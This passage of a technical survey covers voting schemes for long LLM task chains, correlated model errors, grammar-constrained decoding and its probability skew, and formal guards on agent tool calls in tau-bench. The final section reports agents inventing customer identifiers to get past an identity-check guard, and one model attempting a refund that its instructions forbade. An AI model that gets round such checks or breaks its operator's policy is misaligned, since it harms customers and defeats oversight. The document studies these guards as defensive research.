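|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting thus failed completely on a 195-move task, although it had succeeded on one of more than a million moves. The number of steps matters much less than the error rate on the worst step. Pushkin and Abbé did not use red-flagging, and they are unsure whether it would catch errors the model makes consistently.

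The model usually chose the right move on the hard steps but wrote down the new position incorrectly, for example by leaving out one piece from a long row of identical red ones. Pushkin and Abbé did not allow tools, but a system that let an ordinary program update the board would avoid this error.

Their own method, LEAD, first samples several single-move answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD takes a vote among the predictions for the current move. This helps because a model that gets a move wrong when starting from it often gets it right when starting one move earlier. LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting at n = 13. It can also accept a wrong move if all the first answers agree on it, which happened so often in some larger puzzles that Pushkin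 and Abbé had to increase the number of first answers to 70.

### What the puzzle makes easy

The Tower of Hanoi suits MAKER in other ways too. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each step is well defined, with one right answer and a fixed format, so a program can tell whether two replies agree. A research report or a negotiation, by contrast, has no obvious smallest step, and two good replies to the same request rarely match word for word.

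The position of the disks also contains all the information the next call needs. In most work, an agent handing over to another has to summarise what has happened so far, and may leave something out. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this loss by multiplying the chance of success by e⁻ʰ at each handoff. If h is 0.02, 100 handoffs reduce the chance of success to 14% of what it would otherwise be. For a million handoffs to reduce it by no more than 5%, h would have to be below about one in 20 million. Voting cannot make up for a poor summary, because every voter reads the same one.

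When handoffs lose information, one step per call may no longer be best. In Anchan and Sen's model, a longer context makes each step riskier, so the best number of steps per agent balances this risk against the loss at handoffs. In a simple version where the risk rises steadily, this number is about √(2h/g), where h is the loss per handoff and g is the added risk per step. For an agent checking a ledger, their illustrative values of h = 0.02 and g = 0.002 give four or five transactions per agent. They then measured both effects for one model on a real ledger task and predicted that a chain of five-step agents would beat a single agent on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. The chain did better at all three lengths, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time.

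Meyerson and colleagues agree that a short program can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether a system of language models can carry out very long tasks. They anticipate the objection that real tasks often tolerate a few errors, and reply that some safety-critical ones do not and that aiming for zero errors exposes problems researchers would otherwise overlook. They supplied the strategy so that they could test execution separately from planning. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, names planning and idea generation as the next step.

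Meyerson and colleagues also report a first experiment in which the system has to find its own steps. Some agents propose ways of splitting a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each half. Using gpt-4.1-mini for every role, this system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. Multiplication has clear parts and a single right answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about open-ended work. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break into small enough steps.

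### When voters make the same mistakes

The voting formula assumes that each reply is independent and has the same chance of being right. If a model has a 5% chance of error on every question, a large majority vote is almost always right. But voting doesn't help if the model's 5% error rate comes from questions it always gets wrong. Anchan and Sen prove more generally that, as the number of votes grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases on which a single reply is wrong more than half the time (cases where it is wrong exactly half the time count half).

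Adding voters therefore soon stops helping if their errors are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) derives an effective number of independent voters for n voters with correlation γ:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

With γ = 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters varies from case to case about as much as that of ten independent voters.

Measured correlations are much higher than 0.1. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions were correct. They estimated a latent correlation, which measures how far shared causes drive two judges' votes. The median was 1.00 between repeated samples from the same model, and a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single sample. The average was still about 0.6 between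 open-weight models from different families.

In Li and Hai's simplest model, where all judges are equally accurate and equally correlated, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is the accuracy of one judge, ρ is the latent correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% to only about 14%, however many judges vote.

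Tests on other kinds of question also found little benefit from combining different models. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) asked three models to determine the outcomes of 1,189 events from the same search results. Weighted voting was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Majority voting among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

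MAKER's votes also came from repeated samples of one model, yet they were rarely wrong together, probably because slips in copying a list of disks vary from one attempt to the next. A mistaken belief about the law would recur across attempts, so the evidence from the Tower of Hanoi does not apply to steps that depend on knowledge or judgement.

Votes can still help detect doubtful cases. In Kota's test, the answers were 97.9% accurate when all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions. A system could accept those answers and send the rest to a person. Even this accuracy would be far too low for a long chain of steps, since a chain of 100 steps at 97.9% would be entirely right only 12% of the time.

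### Agent networks as error-correcting codes

In coding theory terms, MAKER uses a repetition code, which protects a message by sending each part several times. Engineers usually prefer codes that add checks linking different parts of the message, because these need fewer extra symbols. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) applies the theory of one such family, low-density parity-check codes, to agents that check one another's work.

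One method divides a task into small claims, such as "step 3 of this proof is valid". One agent judges each claim or abstains. Other agents or programs run checks on small groups of claims, and a check passes if every claim in its group is true and fails otherwise. Suppose agents have confirmed steps 1 and 2 of a four-step proof but abstained on steps 3 and 4. If a check on steps 2 and 4 passes, step 4 must be valid. If a check on steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, step 3 must be invalid. The network of agents and checks has then judged all four steps, although two agents abstained.

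Sometimes the checks cannot settle a group of claims. If the only check on steps 3 and 4 covers both and fails, it does not show which step is wrong, and further rounds of messages do not help. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call such a group a certificate-stopping set, after the stopping sets of coding theory. The remedy is to add a check that links one of the unresolved claims to claims already settled.

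For large random networks, a method called density evolution predicts how many claims remain unresolved. The classical case uses parity checks, which report whether the number of true claims in a group is odd or even, so a check settles a claim once all the others in its group are known. Suppose each claim belongs to three checks and each check covers six claims. Let ε be the share of agents that abstain, and xₜ the chance that a message from a claim to a check is still blank after t rounds. The message stays blank only if the agent abstained and neither of the claim's other two checks has settled it:

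xₜ₊₁ = ε · (1 − (1 − xₜ)⁵)²

If 40% of agents abstain, xₜ falls to zero and the network settles almost every claim. If 45% abstain, xₜ stops falling at about 0.36 and about 32% of claims remain unresolved. The threshold between these outcomes is about 43%, so a small change in the reliability of individual agents can determine whether the whole network succeeds.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik extend this analysis to checks like those in the proof example, and to checks and messages that can fail. But they assume that agents and checks give either a correct answer or none, and they leave confidently wrong answers and correlated failures to future work. This assumption fits a proof checker that sometimes runs out of time much better than it fits a language model acting as a judge. Red-flagging brings MAKER somewhat closer to the assumption, because it turns some wrong answers into missing ones that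 the program can request again.

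## Grammar-constrained decoding: legal tokens, skewed or unfinished outputs

MAKER discards badly formatted replies and requests new ones. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents them by masking every next token that would break a required format. Programs that read a model's output often need this, because a single missing curly brace can make JSON (a common text format for data) unreadable. Model providers offer it as "JSON mode" or "structured outputs", and agents rely on it to write tool calls.

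The mask guarantees a well-formed output if generation ends, but generation may reach the length limit first. Masking can also distort the probabilities of the legal outputs, and a well-formed output can still be wrong.

### From a grammar to a mask

A grammar is a specification written as rules for building legal texts. Software can derive one from a JSON schema, which lists the fields an object must have and the type of each. Suppose the schema requires a single field x that holds a whole number, as in {"x":12}. Ignoring spaces and minus signs, this grammar compiles into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the text:

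| State | Example of the text so far | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | { |
| 1 | { | "x" |
| 2 | {"x" | : |
| 3 | {"x": | any digit |
| 4 | {"x":12 | any digit, or } |
| 5 | {"x":12} | the end token |

At each step, the decoder looks up the current state, masks every token that is not legal there, rescales the rest and draws one.

Real formats add two complications. First, braces that can nest to any depth require a pushdown automaton, which also keeps a stack of the open braces. Second, the model's tokens rarely line up with the grammar's symbols. One token may contain a brace and a quotation mark, while another holds only part of a field name, so the software has to work out which tokens in the vocabulary fit. Tools such as XGrammar and SynCode do much of this work in advance. In a test reported in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*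 (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026), masking slowed generation by only 8%.

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every token the mask allows leaves a text that some continuation could make legal, and that the mask allows the end token only when the text is already legal. Any output that ends with the end token is therefore legal. The mask enforces the safety part of the requirement exactly, but the liveness part, that the text eventually ends, depends on the model.

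Alpay and Senturk also show that two grammars for the same set of texts always produce the same masks but can require different amounts of computation. For one ambiguous grammar, any engine that tracks every possible parse must do work per token that grows with the square of the text's length. An equivalent grammar needs only constant work per token.

### How masking skews the probabilities

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the distortion with strings of five bits. The model picks each bit with a fair coin, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Sampling without the grammar and discarding the illegal strings would give each of the 17 legal strings probability 1/17.

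Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. Both 0 and 1 are legal first bits, so the mask changes nothing at the first step. After a 0, however, the only legal bit is another 0, so the decoder always writes 00000. All 15 illegal strings begin with 0, and masking moves all of their probability to 00000. Each string that begins with 1 keeps its probability of 1/32.

For any legal text, the probability under masking is

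p(text) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the total probability that the model gives to legal tokens at step t of that text. For 00000, Z₁ is 1 and the other four are 1/2, so the probability rises from 1/32 to 16/32. For a string that begins with 1, every Zₜ is 1. The texts that gain most are those that pass through points where the model gave most of its probability to illegal tokens.

Rescaling the probabilities at every step causes the skew. It also makes low-temperature sampling differ from sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. Speculative decoding would not remove the skew, because it reproduces the next-token probabilities it has to match, including masked ones.

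### The missing factor

Write h(prefix) for the probability that the model, running without a mask, would complete the prefix into a legal text. The probability that token v comes next and the finished text is legal is p(v | prefix) · h(prefix + v). Dividing by the probability that the finished text is legal gives the correct next-token probability:

p(v | prefix, legal) = p(v | prefix) · h(prefix + v) / h(prefix)

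In the five-bit example, h is 17/32 at the start, 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The correct probabilities for the first bit are therefore

- for 0: 1/2 · (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17
- for 1: 1/2 · 1 / (17/32) = 16/17

Masking removes tokens for which h is zero and otherwise ignores h. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the correct next-token probabilities exactly when h is the same for every legal token. They also prove that, at a single step, the KL divergence of the masked probabilities from the correct ones is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest h among legal tokens. For the first bit, this bound is log 16, or 2.8 nats, while the actual divergence is about 0.8 nats.

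Like the weights needed to sharpen whole texts, h depends on every possible continuation, so computing it exactly is rarely practical. Estimating h by sampling also takes a lot of computation. If h is 1%, an estimate with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points requires about 10,000 unconstrained continuations, and the decoder would need such an estimate for each candidate token at every step.

### Ending within the token budget

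A grammar-constrained decoder can write opening braces indefinitely, since each one could still be closed later. Unlike truncated sampling, the grammar mask does not permanently remove the end token, but nothing makes the model close the braces before it reaches the length limit.

Dang and colleagues solve this with a look-ahead mask that extends the bracket counter described earlier to any finite automaton, using two passes:

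- The backward pass starts from the accepting states, where the text is complete, and works back one token at a time. For each state and each number of tokens left, it records whether the text can still be completed. In the automaton for {"x":12}, state 4 needs at least one more token, state 3 needs two, and state 0 needs five.
- The forward pass runs during generation. It tracks the states that the prefix could have reached and finds, for every candidate token, the states that would follow.

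The mask allows a token if the output can still be completed in time from at least one of the states the token leads to. Both passes operate on matrices of zeros and ones, which graphics processors do quickly.

Suppose the budget is seven tokens, not counting the end token, and the text so far is `{"x":198`, which uses six tokens, with one per digit. Another digit would leave no room for the closing brace. An ordinary mask would allow that digit, but the look-ahead mask allows only the brace. If the number should have been 1984, the output is complete, well-formed JSON with the wrong number.

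Dang and colleagues compared the two masks on 1,000 function-calling tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a budget of 128 tokens. About 5% of the JSON outputs broke the constraint with ordinary masking, even when the system generated 16 candidates in parallel, while none did with the look-ahead mask. The look-ahead mask slowed generation by 10%, and the ordinary mask slowed it by 8%.

Deep nesting greatly increases the computation this approach needs. A length limit also limits nesting depth, so a finite automaton can in principle replace the stack, but it needs a separate state for every possible content of the stack. With two kinds of bracket nested up to 20 deep, that is about two million states. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) avoids this growth for the grammars of most programming and data languages. Clearing a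 stack means clearing its top symbol in some number of tokens, then clearing the rest in the tokens that remain. The method therefore stores results for single stack symbols and combines them as needed, which takes polynomial rather than exponential time.

Dang and colleagues report that, as far as they know, the deployed systems, including OpenAI's, use ordinary masks and cannot guarantee a finished output within a token limit. They give no example of endless output from a commercial product, so they don't show how often the missing guarantee matters.

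*ExtractBench* (2026) reports other failures in the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema standard and rejects some schemas. Even when a mode accepts the schema and returns valid JSON, it can extract data from documents less accurately than a model given the schema only in its prompt. None of the outputs was valid for company filings, which used a schema of 369 fields.

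### Well-formed text about things that do not exist

A fixed grammar can require a column name in a database query, but it cannot ensure that the database has that column. *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 90 SQL queries were generated with a mask that allowed any name in that position. All 90 referred to a column that did not exist. Even models that know a language well can make such errors, because they carry over names from a related language or an older version.

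Zhang and colleagues address this by building part of the grammar during generation. The software keeps a list of the names available at that point, such as the database's columns and the variables declared so far, and the mask allows only those names, so the output cannot refer to missing objects. The share of SQL queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%, but the system produced 11% to 18% fewer tokens per second than with ordinary masking. The mask guarantees only that a name exists, so a query can still use a real but wrong column.

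### Do format constraints lower accuracy?

Experiments disagree about whether a required format makes models worse at solving problems, and about whether the request or the mask is to blame. Three of them measured the two effects separately. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, used the MATH500 problems and JSON, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also tested JSON. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

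| Source | Models | Asking for the format | Adding the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open-weight models (average) | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| Reddy and colleagues | Six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters | −0.2 to −5.2 | −9.4 to −27.6 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Three models | −5.7 to +3.4 | −1.2 to −25.3 |

A fourth result, from *Constrained Decoding* by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), is that masking does no harm if the prompt and the required format stay the same. In one test, a second model turned finished reasoning into a short answer, and applying the mask to that answer raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for each of the six models that had written the reasoning.

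They also prove that if the right answer is legal, masking makes it at least as likely as it was before. This follows from the formula for masked probabilities, because each Zₜ is at most 1 and dividing by them never lowers the probability of a legal text. Because of the skew, the right answer can still be less likely than it would be if the system discarded illegal strings and tried again. Suppose the right answer in the five-bit example is 10110. Its probability is 1/32 with or without the mask, but it would be 1/17 with retrying.

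The proof assumes that the reasoning before the answer is the same with and without the mask, and that a right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Neither assumption held in Reddy and colleagues' comparison, which gave credit for a right answer in any format and let the unmasked model work through the problem first. In their example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x and return an object with a single field for the final answer. The masked model had to answer at once and gave 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

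Whether a model has room to reason may therefore explain much of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues describe the models in their main comparison as producing their reasoning and the required structure together, and the mask lowered those models' scores only slightly. But room to reason cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also varies widely between models in the same experiment. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, the mask lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3.

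Stronger models do not always handle masking better. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with masked JSON than in free text. GPT-5.4 nano also did well when the prompt only asked for a format, but masking its output as XML lowered its mathematics score by 59 points. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested models on generating data records. Masking raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75%, but cut the first-attempt accuracy of the very large Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%.

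Small models may also need to write out intermediate results that the schema has no place for. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that they can then give a wrong answer in a valid schema. Software that checks only the format would accept such an answer. According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), *The Constraint Tax* therefore recommends reporting the rate of these answers separately from accuracy and validity.

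### Drafting first, formatting second

Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a draft with no format constraint, then writes the required output under the mask with the draft in its context. A draft that already contains the answer makes the legal tokens more probable, so the mask removes less probability mass.

Reddy and colleagues measure the effect of the mask by the KL divergence of the masked probabilities from the model's own. At each step this is log(1/Z), where Z is the total probability of the legal tokens. If a model gives the opening brace a 1% probability and the mask allows only that token, the divergence is 4.6 nats. If the draft raises that probability to 90%, the divergence falls to 0.1 nats. They call the sum over all steps a projection tax.

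This tax averages 1.4 nats in the five-bit example. Any method that writes only legal strings incurs at least log(32/17), or 0.6 nats, and the skew adds the other 0.8. A draft can reduce both parts because it changes the probabilities that the mask acts on.

With a draft, accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of model and test. On grade-school mathematics, it rose from 15% to 39% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 95% for a 14-billion-parameter model. On MATH500, the draft recovered only part of the accuracy lost under the mask. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 76.0% of the problems in free text, 47.6% under the mask and 58.6% with a draft followed by the mask. Lee and colleagues also found that writing freely first and reformatting afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. Both methods require the system to generate a draft as well as the output.

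### Ways to correct the skew

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model generates texts without the constraint and the program discards illegal ones until a legal one appears. The probabilities are exact, but the average number of attempts is 1/h, where h is the chance that an unconstrained text is legal. That average is about two in the five-bit example and 1,000 if one text in 1,000 is legal.

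ASAp (Park et al., 2024) subtracts the probability of each illegal branch it finds from its estimate of h for the prefixes leading to that branch. One visit to 00000 would reveal every illegal branch after the first 0, and the probabilities would be correct from then on. Real grammars have far more illegal branches. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), ASAp slows down when there are many errors because it must discover each one before excluding it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

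Sequential Monte Carlo, which Loula and colleagues applied to this problem in 2025, writes several partial texts, called particles, in parallel under the mask. At each step, the program multiplies each particle's weight by Z and redraws the particles in proportion to their weights. In the five-bit example, a particle that begins with 0 loses half its weight at each of the next four steps and ends with 1/16, while one that begins with 1 keeps its full weight. Equal numbers of both would give 00000 a share of (1/16) / (1/16 + 1) = 1/17. The result is approximate with only a few particles, and there is no correction with just one.

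Dang and colleagues add a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the language model. The surrogate is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and produces a token from each. With this model, the backward pass can calculate the probability of a legal completion instead of only checking whether one exists. The decoder uses this probability as its estimate of h, and sequential Monte Carlo corrects for the surrogate's errors.

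SHIM, the method of Özgü and colleagues, uses a small model to predict h directly from the candidate token and the internal state of the masking software, which already records where the text stands in the grammar. The model learns from 1,000 free texts per grammar, each labelled as legal or not. The decoder multiplies the probability of each legal token by the predicted h and rescales.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the language model itself, using reinforcement learning on outputs it generates under the mask, without any correct answers. An output earns a high reward if the original model assigns it high probability given the input and could also reconstruct the input from it. The second condition discourages bland outputs that would fit almost any input.

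| Method | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Exact probabilities | 1/h attempts on average |
| ASAp | Exact probabilities in the limit of many samples | Can need thousands of samples to converge |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Exact probabilities in the limit of many particles | About one full generation per particle |
| Hidden Markov surrogate | Legal output within the budget, with approximate probabilities | 3 to 10 times slower than free generation, plus a few hours of training |
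| SHIM | Legal output if generation ends, with approximate probabilities | At most 1.25 times the running time of masking, plus up to five minutes of training per grammar |
| GrammarRL | Legal output if generation ends, with no claim about probabilities | No extra cost per output, but retraining for each grammar |

Özgü and colleagues compared SHIM with masking and ASAp on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. The KL divergence from the correct distribution averaged 0.16 for masking and about 0.04 for SHIM. ASAp averaged 0.35, but they stopped it after 100 samples per grammar because it was slow. On the full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes per sample, compared with 3 to 4 seconds for SHIM.

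The comparison may understate the skew that remains. Özgü and colleagues calculated the divergence only over legal texts that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples from the model. This calculation would not penalize a decoder for often writing a legal text that the model itself almost never produces, which is the kind of error masking causes in the five-bit example. SHIM is also not guaranteed to improve on masking. Its more complex version did worse than masking on 3 of the 14 grammars, and masking came closest to the correct distribution for the one SQL query that combined two tables.

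Using more particles can help more than using a better method of proposing tokens. When Dang and colleagues generated SQL queries, accuracy rose from 59.8% with one particle to 67.2% with eight under ordinary masking, and from 56.2% to 69.1% with the hidden Markov surrogate.

Correcting the skew restores the model's own preferences among legal outputs, but those preferences may not be good. Tuccio and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to translate English into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language. Taking the most probable legal token at each step scored 33.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. A sampling method that corrected the skew using ten samples scored 30.2, and GrammarRL scored 55.4. But when the same model classified scientific abstracts, the sampling method scored 44.2 points and GrammarRL scored 40.0.

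Across three tasks and three model sizes, GrammarRL scored an average of 9.8 points higher than always choosing the most probable legal token. Beam search that kept the three best partial outputs at each step sometimes scored higher than GrammarRL without any training. For finding names in text with an 8-billion-parameter model, beam search scored 85.7 and GrammarRL scored 78.7.

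## Ordering rules for an agent's tool calls

A grammar can make every tool call well formed, but it cannot stop a call that comes too early. A customer-service agent that reads an order before identifying the customer can leak a stranger's address even if its calls are valid JSON. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of calls. It lets a call run only if the whole history, with that call added, can still satisfy the rules. Every run that finishes normally therefore obeys the rules throughout. Some runs never finish, though, and the rules may not capture the policy's intent.

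### From a policy to a formula

The example comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent helps the customer with tools connected to a shop's or an airline's database. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. For the tool that reads an order, Agent-C's version of the rule requires an earlier call that looked up a user by email. That lookup must have succeeded, and the order must exist and belong to the user it found. In logical notation, with the calls numbered in order, the core of the rule is

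∀t, o: read(t, o) → ∃t′ < t, ∃u: found(t′, u) ∧ owner(o) = u

If call t reads order o, then an earlier call t′ must have found a user u who owns o. This is a safety property, because no later call can undo a violation.

Agent-C records the trajectory so far in a trace, with one entry per tool call. Each entry holds the tool's name, its arguments, its output and some facts about the database just before the call. The rule needs these facts because the history may not contain them. For example, no earlier output shows who owns an order that the agent has not yet read. Agent-C looks up these facts through small read-only functions, which the tools' developers have to write.

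The rule language can also require that one call eventually follow another, that every call to a tool satisfy some condition, or that a certain sequence of calls occur.

### Checking a proposed call

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It parses the call and checks that the arguments have the right types.
2. It looks up the database facts that the rules mention.
3. It adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula.
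4. It passes the formula to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true. A solution exists if at least one continuation of the trace satisfies all the rules.
5. If Z3 finds a solution, the call runs and its output goes into the trace. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call, and the model tries again.

Requiring that every continuation satisfy the rules would be too strict, since an agent can follow almost any trace with a violation.

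In one τ-bench task, a customer, Sofia Li, wants to return a camera and gives her order number. If the model proposes reading the order before looking up her account, the formula has no solution, because no later call can make up for the missing lookup. The model has to look up Sofia's account first. Reading the order is then compliant, because the database lists that user as its owner. If the order belonged to someone else, Agent-C would still reject the call.

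How the model retries depends on whether Agent-C can access its token probabilities. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to the start of an argument or the tool's name and resample from there. Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the beginning. With the small model Qwen3-8B, going back used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than prompting again, and raised the share of shop tasks completed from 36.5% to 42.1%.

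Resampling one call at a time, like masking one token at a time, does not account for how likely each allowed call is to lead to a complete trajectory that follows the rules.

### From one call to the whole trajectory

Call a trace compliant if at least one continuation satisfies all the rules. The guarantee for the whole trajectory then follows by induction on the number of calls:

- **Start.** The empty trace is compliant unless the rules contradict one another. If they do, no trace is compliant and Agent-C rejects every call.
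- **Step.** Suppose the trace is compliant after n calls. Agent-C adds another call only if the longer trace is compliant too.
- **End.** When the model stops calling tools and writes its answer, Agent-C checks that the trace satisfies the rules with nothing further added.

Every run that passes the final check has obeyed all the rules, whichever model produced it. The proof involves no probabilities, so the guarantee holds equally for runs of any length, whereas a union bound weakens as the number of steps grows. The final check alone could certify a finished run, but the earlier checks are needed to stop a forbidden refund before the money leaves.

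The step also has to cover the tool's output, which arrives after the check. Kamath and colleagues argue that an output cannot make a compliant trace non-compliant, because rules can refer only to the outputs of earlier calls. This is true of rules about what must come before a call, but it can fail when a rule requires a later call. Suppose an agent that opens a file must close it, closing requires a successful login, and the agent may try to log in only once. After the agent opens the file, the login is compliant because it might succeed. If it fails, the file stays open and no compliant continuation is left, though the final check still prevents the run from counting as compliant.

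### When no compliant call turns up

Agent-C limits the number of attempts the model gets at each call. When the attempts run out, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context instead. The message cannot break a rule, since it changes nothing in the database and no rule refers to it. The model may then ask the customer for an email address, pass the case to a person, or keep proposing the same forbidden call. If the model tries to finish while a required follow-up is outstanding, Agent-C ends the run with an error status. The theorem does not cover such runs.

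The guarantee therefore covers safety but not task completion. For example, an agent that never reads an order satisfies the identification rule. Z3 has two minutes for each formula, and Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds a solution, so a timeout can block a legitimate call but cannot let a forbidden one through.

Blocking an agent's forbidden actions can greatly reduce how many tasks it completes. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study of two open-weight models in which a guard stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Blocked agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check, and when the guard blocked those too, they invented more. Nobody has repeated the study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its figures as very low.

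### Results on τ-bench

Agent-C did not have this problem. Across 199 tasks, the share of runs that obeyed the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These averages include 34 tasks that Kamath and colleagues wrote to provoke violations. On the 165 ordinary tasks, the models started from a higher level:

| Model and tasks | Obeyed the policy, no guard | Completed within the policy, no guard | Completed within the policy, Agent-C |
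|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The gains in completion are small. With only 50 airline tasks, 1.5 percentage points is less than one task. A task also counts as completed only if the agent obeyed the policy, so some of the gain may come from runs that, without the guard, reached the right result by breaking the policy. The results are good evidence that the guard does little harm to strong models' performance, but weaker evidence that it improves it.

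The difference was larger on the 17 shop tasks designed to provoke violations. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the simulated customer wanted in 29% of runs and GPT-5 in 4%. With Agent-C, neither ever did. In one of these tasks, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

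Kamath and colleagues tested two other guards, but only with the open-weight Qwen3 models. AgentSpec uses rules that each consist of a triggering event, a condition and a response such as blocking the call. DynaGuard is a language model with 8 billion parameters that reads the policy in English and judges each call. The results for Qwen3-32B on the ordinary tasks were:

| Guard | Shop: obeyed the policy | Shop: completed | Airline: obeyed the policy | Airline: completed |
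|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard let through calls that the policy forbids, and in one run that Kamath and colleagues examined, it also rejected so many calls that the task failed. AgentSpec did much better and completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C. In one of its failures, the agent correctly identified a customer but then read someone else's order. Kamath and colleagues attribute such failures to AgentSpec's rules, which cannot refer to the data behind the tools. But they wrote those rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones. Dantas and colleagues report that in other domains, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by programming agents and every hazardous action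 in a test with embodied agents, and that checking a rule took milliseconds.

Agent-C is slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without a guard.

### Proving the plan first

Agent-C's solver checks that some sequence of calls would satisfy the rules, but not that this sequence would do what the customer wants. An agent can therefore follow the rules into a position from which it cannot complete the task. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, try to avoid this by making the model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph of steps, with branches that depend on what the tools return. Soteria translates it into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, and tries to prove three things:

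- Every call meets the conditions its tool places on its inputs.
- The plan has no unreachable steps and no dead ends.
- Every path through the plan obeys every rule.

Suppose the plan for cancelling a flight reservation looks up the booking, checks that it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. The airline's policy also requires checking that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. The proof fails because one path reaches the cancellation without that check. The model then gets a description of the fault and repairs the plan.

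The proof covers every result the tools might return, as long as they behave as specified, whereas Agent-C deals with results only as they arrive. But the proof applies only to the plan, and the language model that carries out the plan may depart from it. In tests by He and colleagues on 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations with verified plans alone, and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Some plans also remain only partly verified after eight repair attempts. Soteria therefore adds a monitor that checks every call against the rules, much as Agent-C does, and this brought both counts to zero.

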